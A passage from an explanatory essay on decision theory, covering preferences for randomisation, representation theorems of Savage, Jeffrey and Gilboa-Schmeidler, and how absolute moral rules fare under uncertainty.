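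The utilities of actions don't depend on who is right. The formula for U(a) uses the probability of each outcome given the action, and Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have those probabilities without having one for the action itself. Gambles over actions don't need one either, because a device supplies their probabilities. Bets on what our agent will do can still measure how much more she values keeping the promise than lying, even if they can't measure how likely she thinks she is to lie. She starts to accept bets on lying when the net gain passes 0.24, which equals U(K) − U(L) with the penalty for lying included.

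### Wanting chance to decide

So far the agent has cared about gambles only because of the actions they might lead to. But people sometimes prefer a gamble to any of the actions it could lead to.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used such a preference against Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which assumes that an impartial observer satisfies the axioms. Suppose a society has one indivisible good and two equally deserving people. The observer may be indifferent about who gets the good but prefer to toss a coin, because the toss gives each person a fair chance. Diamond was willing to accept the independence axiom for an individual's choices but not for society's.

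Mark Machina later gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. If Abigail wins, Benjamin can point out that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. She can keep to the result only if she cares about a risk that is already over.

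Suppose the mother ranks gambles by p(1 − p), where p is Abigail's chance of getting the treat. Giving it to either child outright scores 0, and a fair toss scores 1/4. Her preferences are complete and transitive because she ranks gambles by a number, and continuous because that number changes smoothly with p. They violate only independence. The two certain gifts are equally good, so independence requires that mixing each of them half and half with a certain gift to Benjamin give equally good results. But mixing in the gift to Abigail produces the fair toss, which scores 1/4, while mixing the gift to Benjamin with itself leaves a certain gift to Benjamin, which scores 0. The same formula fits Diamond's observer, who violates independence in the same way.

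Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, discusses a married couple who want to live in different places and would rather toss a coin than simply choose either place. Each spouse alone may satisfy all the axioms. Suppose each assigns utility 1 to their preferred place and 0 to the other. If we add their expected utilities, every option scores 1 and there is no reason to toss a coin. If we multiply them, which is in effect what Garrabrant recommends, either place scores 1 × 0 = 0 and a fair toss scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. He accepts that the couple then violates independence, and takes this as a reason to reject the axiom.

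A coin toss can score highest even if the couple prefers one place to the other. Suppose the wife would get 0.2 from living where her husband wants to live, and he would still get nothing from her choice. His choice scores 0.2, hers scores 0, and a fair toss scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This violates even a weaker condition, betweenness, under which a mixture of two options is never better than both.

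If the outcomes include whether the procedure was fair, these preferences need not violate any axiom. But if the outcomes are only who gets the treat or where the couple lives, no utilities can represent these preferences, because the average of two numbers is never higher than both. The method we used to find c also fails. If we value gambles by p(1 − p), a 1/4 chance for Abigail is as good as a 3/4 chance, so an indifference no longer identifies a single gamble.

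### Do people choose to randomise?

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2015, published in 2017) tested this with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of lotteries for tokens worth five cents each. Some pairs had a clearly better lottery, but the hard pairs did not. One hard pair offered equal chances of 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens against equal chances of 19, 32, 38 or 86 tokens, and both lotteries had the same average.

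In one part of the experiment, the students chose between the lotteries in each pair several times, with other questions in between, and the experimenters didn't tell them about the repetition. In another part, the students answered the same question three times in a row and knew this in advance. The experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round from these parts, so nobody could assemble a portfolio by varying her answers. Someone who picks one lottery twice and the other once has in effect chosen a gamble that gives her the first with probability 2/3. If her preferences satisfy expected utility and she prefers one of the lotteries, she should pick it all three times.

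| What the students did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed their answer when repetitions were far apart | 90% |
| Changed their answer when repetitions came in a row | 71% |
| Paid one token at least once to let a coin decide | 29% |

Students changed their answers almost exclusively on hard questions. Most of those who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row later said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. In a separate test with stakes ten times as high, half the subjects still varied their answers to a single repeated question.

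The 71% figure is weaker evidence against the axioms than it seems. A student who was indifferent between two lotteries could vary her answers without violating the axioms. Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that indifference explains so much variation, since exact ties should be rare. But they acknowledge that their data don't rule out a model in which a person's tastes change from one question to the next, even when the same question is repeated in a row.

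Choosing the coin is better evidence, because a student who was indifferent or whose tastes had shifted would not pay for it. But far fewer students chose it, and 4% of them paid for it even when one lottery was at least as good as the other whatever happened, so some of these choices were probably mistakes.

In *Flipping a coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) studied people who may want to avoid making a decision. In their experiments, subjects chose twice from the same options, and a random draw determined which choice counted. According to Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, 28% chose differently the second time, and 53% let a coin decide when doing so was free. Dwenger and her co-authors also examined applications to German universities, where applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once and chance determined which one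 counted. About 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other, although they had no strategic reason to. In an earlier working paper, Dwenger and her co-authors suggest that such people are averse to responsibility and would rather let a device decide. Such a person would find it easier to tell a lie if a coin flip had selected it.

Other experiments in the 2022 overview are closer to the mother's problem. In one, subjects could keep €7.50 and leave another person nothing, take €5 each, or toss a coin to decide between these options. About a third tossed the coin, but only 6% did when the choice was between a mug and some money for themselves. In another, which Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong named after Machina's mother, subjects could choose any mixture of two ways to divide money, and about half chose a mixture. These results fit a concern for fairness, though subjects may also have tossed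 the coin to avoid openly choosing the selfish option.

It is well established that people mix their choices, but not that most of them want to. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the finding that people keep varying their answers, and report that neither task difficulty nor mental load explains it. People vary their answers more when the lotteries' most noticeable features conflict, such as the chances of the best and worst prizes. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* used a new experiment to compare three explanations of why people choose mixtures. Random variation in choice accounted for most of the mixtures, while a real taste for mixtures or an inability to compare the options accounted for only a small share.

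Which axiom a person violates also depends on why she randomises. She violates independence if she has a complete ranking and puts the mixture above both options, and completeness if she randomises because she can't compare them. Either way, an observer may not find a single point of indifference. When Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects mix a sure sum with an even gamble between $20 and nothing, the average subject wanted to randomise for every sum from $5.30 to $12. An observer who sets the utility of $0 at 0 and of $20 at 1 needs the one sum with utility 0.5, but the average subject's answers only narrow it to a range almost $7 wide.

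## Changing the probabilities instead of gambling over actions

We can also measure how much the agent dislikes lying by having her rank the same three actions several times, each time changing how likely she thinks it is that her friend would find out about a lie. Because she chooses for herself, we don't have to ask whether a lie picked by a die is the same action as one she chooses.

Suppose, as before, that the friendship thrives if a lie stays hidden and ends if it comes out. If p is the probability that the lie stays hidden, lying has utility p − c, where c is the penalty for lying. Cancelling honestly has utility 0.69 whatever p is. If the agent is indifferent between the two when p is 0.78, c = 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09. We got the same figure from the die, but here she always does the lying herself.

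A gamble over actions at a single risk of discovery gave us only an average of c₁, how much she minds a successful lie, and c₂, how much she minds a discovered one. With a second tie, we can find each separately. Her tie between lying and honesty gives 0.78c₁ + 0.22c₂ = 0.09. If keeping the promise, which is worth 0.85, ties with lying when p is 0.94, then 0.94c₁ + 0.06c₂ = 0.09. Both equations hold only if c₁ and c₂ are both 0.09.

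### What a tie reveals

In general, suppose action a is better than action b by x in state 1 and worse by y in state 2. If state 1 has probability p, the expected utility of a exceeds that of b by

px − (1 − p)y.

If the agent is indifferent when p is 1/4, then x/4 = 3y/4, so x = 3y. If it is indifferent at some other p, the ratio of x to y is (1 − p)/p.

For example, the agent may care about her own free time as well as the friendship. In state 1 nobody else turns up to help her friend, and in state 2 somebody does. She would rather keep her promise in state 1 and cancel honestly in state 2. If she is indifferent when there is a 1/4 chance that nobody else will come, then keeping the promise instead of cancelling gains three times as much utility in state 1 as it loses in state 2.

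The method assumes that x and y stay the same when p changes, but they may not. Someone might think that a lie with a high risk of discovery is worse than a safe one, because it gambles with her friend's feelings. Her penalty would then rise with the risk, and each tie would measure it at only one level of risk. Evidence that changes her beliefs may also change what she wants. If she hears that her friend has asked ten other people for help, she will think somebody else is more likely to come, but she may also feel less bound by her promise.

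### What stays undetermined

These utilities fit the agent who is indifferent at 1/4:

| | Nobody else comes | Somebody else comes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Cancel honestly | 0 | 1 |

If we add 10 to both numbers in the second column, each action's expected utility rises by 10(1 − p). The difference between the actions stays the same for every p, so her ranking of them never changes. But the best of the four cells changes from keeping the promise when nobody else comes to cancelling when somebody else does. We can't infer from her rankings which table is right, because she chooses between actions and never between states.

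All the utilities in the table share one arbitrary unit, as the theorem's utilities do, but each state has its own arbitrary zero. We can set one state's zero relative to another's if we know that something is worth the same to her in both. In the lying example, honest cancellation has the same effects on the friendship whether or not a lie would have come out, so we gave it 0.69 in both states.

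Some tables leave more than this undetermined. If one action is better than another at every belief, the two never tie, so we learn nothing from that pair alone about the size of the difference. If there are only two states and three actions all tie at the same belief, we learn the ratio of gains to losses within each pair, but we can't tell whether one pair has larger differences than another.

### When the rankings fit a table

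Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent's rankings at all possible beliefs fit a single table of utilities. In the version published in 2003, there are four:

- At every belief, the agent's ranking of the actions is complete and transitive.
- If a is at least as good as b at two beliefs, it is at least as good at any weighted average of them, and strictly better if it was strictly better at either.
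- If a is better at one belief and b at another, the two tie at some average of those beliefs.
- For any four actions and any strict order of them, there is a belief at which the agent ranks them in that order. With fewer than four actions, every strict order of them must occur.

When all four conditions hold, there is a table whose expected utilities reproduce every ranking. The table is unique except for its unit and the zero point for each state.

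The second condition plays the role of independence, but it mixes beliefs rather than actions. Someone who dislikes uncertainty itself could violate it. Suppose she would prefer a surprise trip to staying home if she knew it was to the beach, and also if she knew it was to the mountains. She might still stay home if she didn't know which, because she wouldn't know what to pack. Describing the outcomes in more detail, to include "arrived with the wrong clothes", would remove the violation.

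The fourth condition, the diversity axiom, is very demanding. It rules out any agent who prefers one action to another at every belief. It also fails whenever there are three actions and only two states. A belief is then a single number between 0 and 1, and if an agent maximises expected utility, their preference between any two actions reverses at most once as that number increases. Three pairs of actions give at most three reversals, which divide that interval into at most four parts, so at least two of the six strict rankings never occur. With four actions, the axiom requires at least four states, because three states allow at most 18 of the 24 strict rankings.

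In *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*, Perea (2025) points out that diversity excludes many natural cases even when no action is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if another action is at least as good at every belief and better at some. Perea replaces diversity with two axioms, one about three choices and one about four. Both express the idea that the strength of the agent's preference between two actions changes linearly with her belief, so equal steps in probability always change it by equal amounts. If no action is weakly dominated, his full set of axioms holds exactly when some table of utilities fits her preferences.

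An example with four actions and two states shows why an axiom like this is needed. Suppose the agent prefers the first action in each pair when the probability of state 1 is above the figure given for that pair, and the second when it is below.

| Pair | Probability of state 1 at which they tie |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.20 |
| a and c | 0.30 |
| b and c | 0.40 |
| a and d | 0.45 |
| b and d | 0.50 |
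| c and d | 0.60 |

Her ranking is complete and transitive at every belief, and she meets the second and third conditions too, but no table fits her ranking. The belief 0.30 is 0.1 above the tie between a and b and 0.1 below the tie between b and c. Since a and c tie at 0.30, she must prefer a to b as strongly as she prefers c to b there, so the two preferences change at the same rate. By the same reasoning, the tie at 0.50 shows that her preference between c and d also changes at that rate. At 0.40, therefore, a is better than b by as much as d is better than c, and b and c are equally good. That would make a and d equally good at 0.40, but she ties them at 0.45.

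Counting the free utilities gives the same answer. Four actions and two states need eight utilities. The unit and the zero for each state are arbitrary, which leaves only five free numbers to fit six ties. Any three of these actions fit a table, so the axiom she violates is the four-choice one.

*Decision Problems* (Perea, 2025), a chapter of a game theory textbook, treats the table as a finite summary of the agent's rankings at infinitely many beliefs. The textbook assumes throughout that such a table exists, but an agent without one isn't necessarily incoherent. According to Perea's *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* (2025), agents who meet much weaker conditions can still be dynamically consistent, which roughly means they still want to follow their plan when a later decision arrives.

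### Savage's imaginary acts

Savage also avoided gambles over actions, but he varied the acts instead of the beliefs. His agent has one set of beliefs and ranks every function from states to outcomes. With two states and three possible outcomes for the friendship, there are nine such functions, and with ten states there are 59,049. Only a few of them correspond to anything she could do.

The extra functions supply the comparisons that lotteries supply in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. To find out whether the agent thinks a lie would probably stay hidden, we offer her two functions. The friendship thrives under the first if a lie would stay hidden, and under the second if a fair coin lands heads. Otherwise it ends. If she prefers the first function, she thinks a lie is more likely to stay hidden than the coin is to land heads. Savage's axioms also imply that she can divide the states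 into events as improbable as we like. So for every lottery over finitely many outcomes, some function gives those outcomes the same probabilities, and we can find her utilities in the usual way.

Savage's domain includes constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. He used them to define preferences between outcomes. An agent prefers a thriving friendship to a strained one if they prefer the act that always yields the first to the act that always yields the second. But the friendship would then have to thrive even in a state where the friend has discovered an unforgivable lie. The agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes, a requirement that Broome called the rectangular field assumption in *Weighing Goods* (1991). With two states, these functions are the cells of a grid that has the outcomes for one state along the side and the outcomes for the other along the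 top. The agent must rank every cell, including those that make no sense. Describing outcomes in more detail makes more of the cells absurd, because the grid pairs "she lied and he found out" even with states where he never finds out anything.

Robert Aumann raised a related problem in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather have $100 if she lives than $100 if a coin lands heads, because the money would be worthless to him without her. By Savage's method, we would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live. Savage replied that he could imagine the wife dying in the medical sense and yet being restored to her husband in good health. This keeps the theory intact, but it is hard to see what we could learn from a preference about such a case.

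Savage has to find both the probabilities and the utilities from the same preferences. If the value of an outcome can depend on the state, the rankings determine only the product of a state's probability and the utilities in it. For example, rankings that fit two equally likely states also fit probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 if we double the utilities in the first state and multiply those in the second by 2/3. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach, we know the agent's belief when she gives each ranking, so we can let utilities vary between states and still know the probabilities.

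### Constant acts in a game

In a game, the states that matter to a player are the other players' choices. Marco Mariotti argued in 1995 that this gives Savage's extra acts a problem beyond being unrealistic. The other players consider what she can do when they choose, so giving her a new act may give them reason to choose differently.

In the example of the two people who want to meet at X or Y, Savage's theory requires the first player to rank the act "we meet at X, wherever the second player goes". If she really had this act, she would take it, since meeting at X is her favourite outcome. A second player who knew this would no longer have any reason to guess where she was going. The first player's estimate of where the second will go was made for the original game, so it may be wrong for the game with this extra act. Yet Savage's theory uses the same probabilities to rank all the acts.

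If we assume the second player doesn't know about the new act, the probabilities stay fixed, but the first player is then ranking options in a game that only she knows she is playing, and she may not value its outcomes in the same way. Gilboa and Schmeidler emphasise that their table includes any psychological or social effects of getting an outcome in this game. Someone might gladly accept $2 from a machine but resent $2 from a person who has kept $98. If we measured the utility of $2 elsewhere and put it into the game, we would miss the resentment.

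Their approach doesn't change the game's actions or states, but it also requires some imagination. A player has to rank her actions even under beliefs she would find absurd, such as the certainty that a sensible opponent will do something ruinous. If the first player became sure that the second would always go to the place that is worse for both of them, she might no longer think the second player worth meeting. Still, most of us can say what we would do if we expected someone to act foolishly, which is much easier than ranking a meeting with someone who isn't there.

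### Jeffrey's theory: actions as news

Richard Jeffrey removed the imaginary acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory the agent ranks propositions, and actions, states and outcomes are all propositions. The value of a proposition, which he called its desirability, is how welcome the news would be that it is true. For an action A and a set of states S, exactly one of which is true,

Des(A) = Σ P(S|A) · Des(A and S).

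P(S|A) is the probability of S given that A is true. With a penalty of 0.09, a lie that stays hidden has desirability 0.91 and a lie that comes out has −0.09. If the agent thinks a lie has a 0.7 chance of staying hidden, the desirability of lying is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × (−0.09) = 0.61.

Jeffrey's agent compares propositions joined by "or", so she never has to consider a friendship that thrives whatever happens. Suppose she thinks she is twice as likely to lie as to keep her promise. The news that she will do one or the other then has desirability (1 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.61)/3 = 0.69, the same as cancelling honestly. A gamble with a 1/3 chance of keeping the promise gave the same tie, but here the weights are her own probabilities for what she will do. Anyone who agrees with Spohn or Levi that such probabilities have no role in deliberation will object to using them here.

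Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem that Jeffrey's theory relies on. Besides completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, the theorem requires that "A or B" rank between A and B when the two are incompatible and one is better. It also requires that different tests of whether two propositions are equally probable agree, and that any proposition the agent gives nonzero probability can be divided without end into more specific ones.

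The theorem gives a less definite result than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Suppose good news, neutral news and bad news are three incompatible propositions that cover every possibility. Two different sets of probabilities and desirabilities fit the same preferences.

| | Probability, first set | Desirability, first set | Probability, second set | Desirability, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
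| Good news | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Neutral news | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bad news | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

"Good or bad" ties with "neutral" in both sets. "Good or neutral" has desirability 1/3 in the first set and 2/7 in the second, so it ranks between good and neutral news in both. All the other combinations also rank the same in both sets. But the step from bad to neutral is as large as the step from neutral to good in the first set, and three times as large in the second. So even ratios of utility differences, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes, can be arbitrary in Jeffrey's theory.

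To get from one set to another, we give a proposition that is certain to be true desirability 0 and choose a number k. Then

P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + k · Des(X)) and Des′(X) = Des(X) / (1 + k · Des(X)).

The second set uses k = 1/2. Any k works as long as 1 + k · Des(X) is positive for every proposition the agent thinks possible. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, only k = 0 works, so each proposition again has a unique probability, and the zero and unit of desirability are arbitrary. Few people would want to assume unlimited desirability just to get this result. Joyce developed another remedy in 1999, which adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable. For example, if she thinks good and bad news are equally likely, the second set is wrong.

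Causal decision theory replaces P(S|A) with the probability that S would be true if the agent performed A. This is just P(S) when she can't influence S. If lying is a sign that a friendship is already failing but doesn't cause the failure, this correlation lowers the value of lying in Jeffrey's formula but not in the causal one.

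## Moral rules about actions when results are uncertain

A moral rule such as "do not lie" expresses a preference about an action regardless of its results. Philosophers call moral theories that contain such rules deontological. The opposing view, consequentialism, is that the right action is the one with the best consequences. So far we have represented an agent's dislike of lying by a penalty c, which good enough results can outweigh. Many people who believe in the rule would say that nothing outweighs it, and this causes a problem when they are unsure whether an action would break it.

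### Restating moral theories as utilities

Philosophers use "consequentialising" to mean turning a moral rule into a utility function. The function can penalise actions because an outcome can include the action. To match a rule against lying, an agent's utility function has to penalise her own lies and ignore everyone else's. Suppose she could stop two other people from lying by telling one lie herself. Minimising the total number of lies would require her to lie, although the rule forbids it. If she also may not lie today to keep herself from lying twice tomorrow, the function has to change from day to day.

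In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) doubts that such a function captures the reason for the rule. If the aim is to prevent a state of affairs, it is puzzling that it should matter so much who brings it about, and when. He thinks moral rules apply to acts, not states of affairs.

In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore accepts rankings that differ from person to person and argues that any plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that permits exactly the same actions. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) defines consequentialism more narrowly, requiring a theory to use one ranking for everybody, always permit at least one option, and give consistent verdicts across different sets of options. Each condition rules out some moral theories. For example, some people think that anyone who has made two incompatible promises acts wrongly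 whatever she does. No utility function can reproduce that verdict, because among finitely many options at least one always has the highest utility.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017), describe a moral theory by the properties that matter in each situation and a ranking of combinations of those properties. Very many theories fit this description, including those in which the other available options affect what matters, as they did for Sen's polite guest. But a ranking gives only an order, so it doesn't settle how bad a small chance of a lie is compared with a lie that is certain.

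An earlier paper, *Act and Value* (1991) by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, does deal with chance. According to Tenenbaum, they prove a theorem that seems to support a version of expected utility for deontological theories. He objects that they assume the values of acts are real numbers, which many deontologists would deny.

Expected utility may also struggle to accommodate permissions to do less than the best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In Tenenbaum's example, many deontologists think you may skip dinner to save one person, and may go to dinner instead of saving two, but may not save one instead of two. If being free to choose either of two options means that they are equally good, then saving one is as good as dinner, and dinner is as good as saving two. By transitivity, saving one is as good as saving two, which contradicts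 the last verdict. We could use a different ranking for each set of options, but Tenenbaum points out that we could then no longer systematically multiply an act's value by its probability.

### Why an absolute ban breaks continuity

An absolute ban on lying is easy to represent if the agent always knows whether she would be lying. The condition of the friendship is worth between 0 and 1, so any penalty above 1 puts every lie below every honest action. But any penalty above 0.01 puts L last among our three actions, so we can't tell from her ranking of them whether she would never lie or merely dislikes lying a little.

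Now suppose her phone sends the invented excuse with probability q and the confirmation otherwise. She prefers keeping the promise to cancelling honestly, and cancelling honestly to lying. Continuity requires that some value of q make the gamble exactly as good as cancelling honestly. But if she rejects lying absolutely, no such value exists, because the gamble is better than cancelling honestly at q = 0 and worse at every higher q.

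To represent this, we need a utility for L that satisfies

(1 − q) × 0.85 + q × u(L) < 0.69

for every q above zero. This means that u(L) must be below 0.85 − 0.16/q. When q is one in a thousand, u(L) must be below about −159, and when q is one in a million, below about −160,000. No real number is low enough for every q. If we ask about only finitely many gambles, one of them has the smallest chance of a lie, and a large enough penalty fits them all.

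Setting u(L) to minus infinity doesn't help, because every gamble with any chance of a lie then has the same expected utility, and a one-in-a-million chance of lying is as bad as lying for certain. Independence also fails, because K is better than C, but an even gamble between K and L ties with an even gamble between C and L.

Almost anything we do carries some risk of breaking a serious moral rule, so the problem also arises outside artificial gambles. Tenenbaum, like earlier writers, presents this as a dilemma. If any risk of a violation makes an action wrong, nothing is permissible, but if only the certainty of a violation makes it wrong, everything is permissible.

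### Putting the duty first

One response is to give up continuity. The agent ranks gambles first by their chance of a lie, preferring a lower chance, and uses expected utility only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ranking, like the earlier one that put hours of help before cheerfulness. It is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence, because mixing two gambles with the same third one shrinks the difference between their chances of a lie but never reverses it. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying every axiom except continuity still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers that we compare in order.

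But tiny risks then outweigh everything else. Tenenbaum imagines a driver taking a truckload of food to a town with a famine. The road takes days, but a shortcut crosses farmland where children often play, and the driver couldn't see them from his cab. During the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. Tenenbaum thinks the driver should then take the shortcut, although he can't be certain that no child is there. A driver who puts the duty not to kill first must take the road if he is even slightly less likely to kill someone on it, however many people starve. Two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of killing someone, so his other values would almost never affect what he does.

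A defender of lexical priority can reply that we should treat extremely small risks as zero. This lets the driver take the shortcut if the chance of hitting a child is small enough, but it requires a cutoff below which a risk is acceptable.

Another defence is that duty applies to what the agent decides, not to what results. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, define purely deontological preferences this way. Such an agent compares decisions first by how well they meet her duty, and considers results only to break ties. If she knows what she is deciding, she isn't uncertain about whether she is violating her duty. This defence works for a rule against lying, because she usually knows whether she means to deceive. It is less helpful for a ban on killing innocent people, since someone can decide to shoot without knowing whether his target is innocent.

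### A limit on acceptable risk

Smith and Jackson (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose we may shoot someone who means to kill but may never shoot an innocent person. A natural proposal is that we may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, such as 0.05.

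Now suppose there are two skiers, each threatening a different group of ten, and each has an independent 0.04 chance of being innocent. Either shot by itself is below the threshold. But if we shoot both, the chance that we kill at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

which is above it. So we may shoot the first skier and we may shoot the second, but we may not shoot both.

A threshold also conflicts with independence. Suppose our agent accepts up to a 0.05 chance of lying. She prefers a gamble with a 0.96 chance of K and a 0.04 chance of L to cancelling honestly. If we mix each option with L, giving L a weight of 0.02, the chance of a lie rises to 0.0592 for the gamble and 0.02 for honest cancellation. Only the first mixture exceeds her limit, so her preference reverses.

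Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the threshold by arguing that moral claims belong to individuals. As Tenenbaum explains their view, each skier has a claim not to be shot unless we are "morally certain" that he is guilty, but the two skiers together have no further claim. This would explain why criminal courts are permissible even though they will almost certainly convict some innocent people over the years. It would still be wrong to punish Jane, who is almost certainly innocent, in order to reduce the number of wrongful convictions.

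In Tenenbaum's counterexample, your car contains a virus that will escape if you drive to buy running shoes. At any moment exactly one person in the world is not immune, and the virus spreads so fast that it will almost certainly reach and kill someone within an hour. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, far below any sensible threshold, but you clearly may not drive. He adds that a particular person will die and will have a complaint that you could have foreseen.

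We could instead apply the threshold to the total risk that one person imposes over her life. After shooting one skier with a 0.04 chance of being innocent, she could impose a further risk of only about 0.01. Whether she may shoot a second skier would then depend on whether she had shot someone years before, which seems irrelevant to that skier's claim against her and to the ten people below him.

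Tenenbaum accepts that each act in a series can be permissible when the whole series isn't. He imagines a man who takes his dog to work in a building where one colleague is severely allergic to dogs. She would be in danger only if she got stuck in the elevator with the dog, so an occasional ride is fine. Then the man becomes the elevator operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but if he brings the dog every day, he will probably harm her eventually. For Tenenbaum, bringing the dog every day is a different act from bringing it once. This seems right about the dog, since the man can leave it at home on most days. It is less satisfying for the skiers, because we would have to let ten people die and would have no reason to choose one group over the other.

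### A penalty multiplied by probability

If we give up absoluteness, we can assign each violation a finite penalty, multiply it by its probability and satisfy all four axioms. The two skiers are then no problem. Let saving ten people be worth B, and let D be the penalty for shooting an innocent person. One shot is worth B − 0.04D and two are worth 2B − 0.08D. If either shot is better than doing nothing, so are both together. (The expected number of innocent people shot is 0.08. The earlier figure of 0.0784 is lower because it counts the case in which both are innocent only once.)

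It is unclear whether a finite penalty can express anything like an absolute rule. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes absolutists as holding that good results can justify small enough risks of violating a duty but never large ones. He says it is notoriously difficult to find a value function that fits this view, because if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk.

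This problem can be avoided if the value of results has an upper limit. Suppose results are worth between 0 and 1, as in the promise example, and the penalty for a violation is 10. No result can then justify more than a 0.1 chance of a violation, but a good enough result can justify a smaller chance. However, an upper limit is hard to accept when lives are at stake. If saving a million people already brings us close to the limit, saving a billion can't be much better.

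Assigning a large penalty to violating a moral constraint also has odd effects when a violation is improbable. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, supposes that some constraints shouldn't be violated even to save a million lives. Suppose you can save ten thousand people by doing something that is probably permissible. A few morally sensitive people think such a constraint forbids it, and you think there is a 1% chance they are right. If a violation is at least as bad as a million deaths, a 1% chance of one is at least as bad as ten thousand deaths. You then have no reason to save the ten thousand, which Pruss finds very implausible.

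The same problem arises when the doubt is about facts rather than about what morality requires, since we can rewrite the case with a 1% chance that the person you must shoot is innocent. Treating moral doubts differently from factual ones therefore doesn't avoid the problem. A defender of penalties could instead accept the result, because anyone who thinks a violation is worse than a million deaths should take a 1% chance of committing one very seriously.

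### Do penalties misdescribe duties?

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to multiply a penalty by a probability at all. He calls this approach the multiplicative model and thinks it suits people who want as much as possible of something valuable. A deontologist doesn't aim to maximise anything, so it is unclear what the product would measure. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, a 10% chance of lying need not be a tenth as disrespectful as definitely lying.

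Suppose you promised to do something for your wife and can't remember what. You are a little more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than to do anything else, though it's still not very likely. If you had a duty to maximise expected promise-keeping, you ought to buy yogurt. Tenenbaum thinks you have no such duty. In his view, you ought to find out what you promised, and if you can't, you are like someone whose car breaks down on the way to keeping a promise. You may owe an apology or some other help. He mentions Seth Lazar's proposal as a possible reply: expected value can make an act permissible without making it a duty. But you were free to buy yogurt anyway, so the proposal explains little here.

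Another of Tenenbaum's cases conflicts directly with continuity. You may not seriously endanger a bystander to stop an attacker, though you may impose a trivial risk on her. Suppose a bystander is running towards the line of fire and you will very probably hit her if you shoot. If you aimed a millimetre to the side, you would still hit the attacker, and the chance of hitting the bystander would be slightly lower. Tenenbaum finds it plausible that such a small difference can't make the shot permissible. But continuity implies that shooting is as good as not shooting at some exact level of risk, so close to that level a millimetre could determine whether the shot is permissible.

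The obvious objection is that if a small step never matters, a long enough series of small steps takes us from a trivial risk to near-certain death. Tenenbaum recognizes this and suggests that the boundary between endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk is vague, like the boundary of baldness, and that in the middle there may be no fact about what is permissible. He admits that every solution of this kind has drawbacks. A defender of penalties must accept an oddly precise boundary, but doesn't have to explain how a series of harmless steps can add up to a wrong.

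Tenenbaum relies on what the agent knows rather than on probabilities. On his view, a host with a vegetarian guest has a duty to serve her a vegetarian meal, and a host who isn't sure whether his guest is vegetarian has to find out. Serving the meal intentionally usually requires knowing that the guest is vegetarian, so ignorance changes which acts are open to the host. Riskier acts fall under different rules, such as one against endangering people except for a very significant good. These rules need not follow the probabilities. Tenenbaum says that he drives badly and shoots even worse, so a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fired at from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering someone.

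Defenders of the multiplicative model object that knowledge isn't enough. In a case Tenenbaum considers, a llama's owner knows that it doesn't spit, so he lets children pet it for money. Then he learns that one girl is so allergic to llama saliva that a single spit would leave her in agony for life. His evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but it now seems wrong to let her pet it. The natural explanation is that he was never completely certain, and that a small chance of terrible harm matters more than the same chance of a minor upset. Tenenbaum replies that with so much at stake, the owner may no longer know that the llama won't spit. This claim about knowledge is controversial. It also makes what the owner knows depend on how bad a mistake would be, which is close to what the multiplicative model was meant to capture.

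A defender can also assign one penalty to shooting at people and another to driving them, since utilities may depend on the action. Tenenbaum grants that some function of probabilities and acts would match almost any set of verdicts, but he objects that the more complicated the function, the less likely it is to explain why the acts are wrong. The theorem requires only that the function match the verdicts. However, Tenenbaum also rejects some rankings that the axioms require, as the bystander case shows.

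### Would you give more if it probably didn't count?

Chen and Schonger looked for evidence that people care about decisions as well as results. In their experiments, a person's decision takes effect only with probability p. Let d be the decision, x(d) the result if it takes effect, and x₀ the fixed result if it doesn't. If v measures how much she values the decision itself and u how much she values results, she maximises

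V(d) = v(d) + p · u(x(d)) + (1 − p) · u(x₀).

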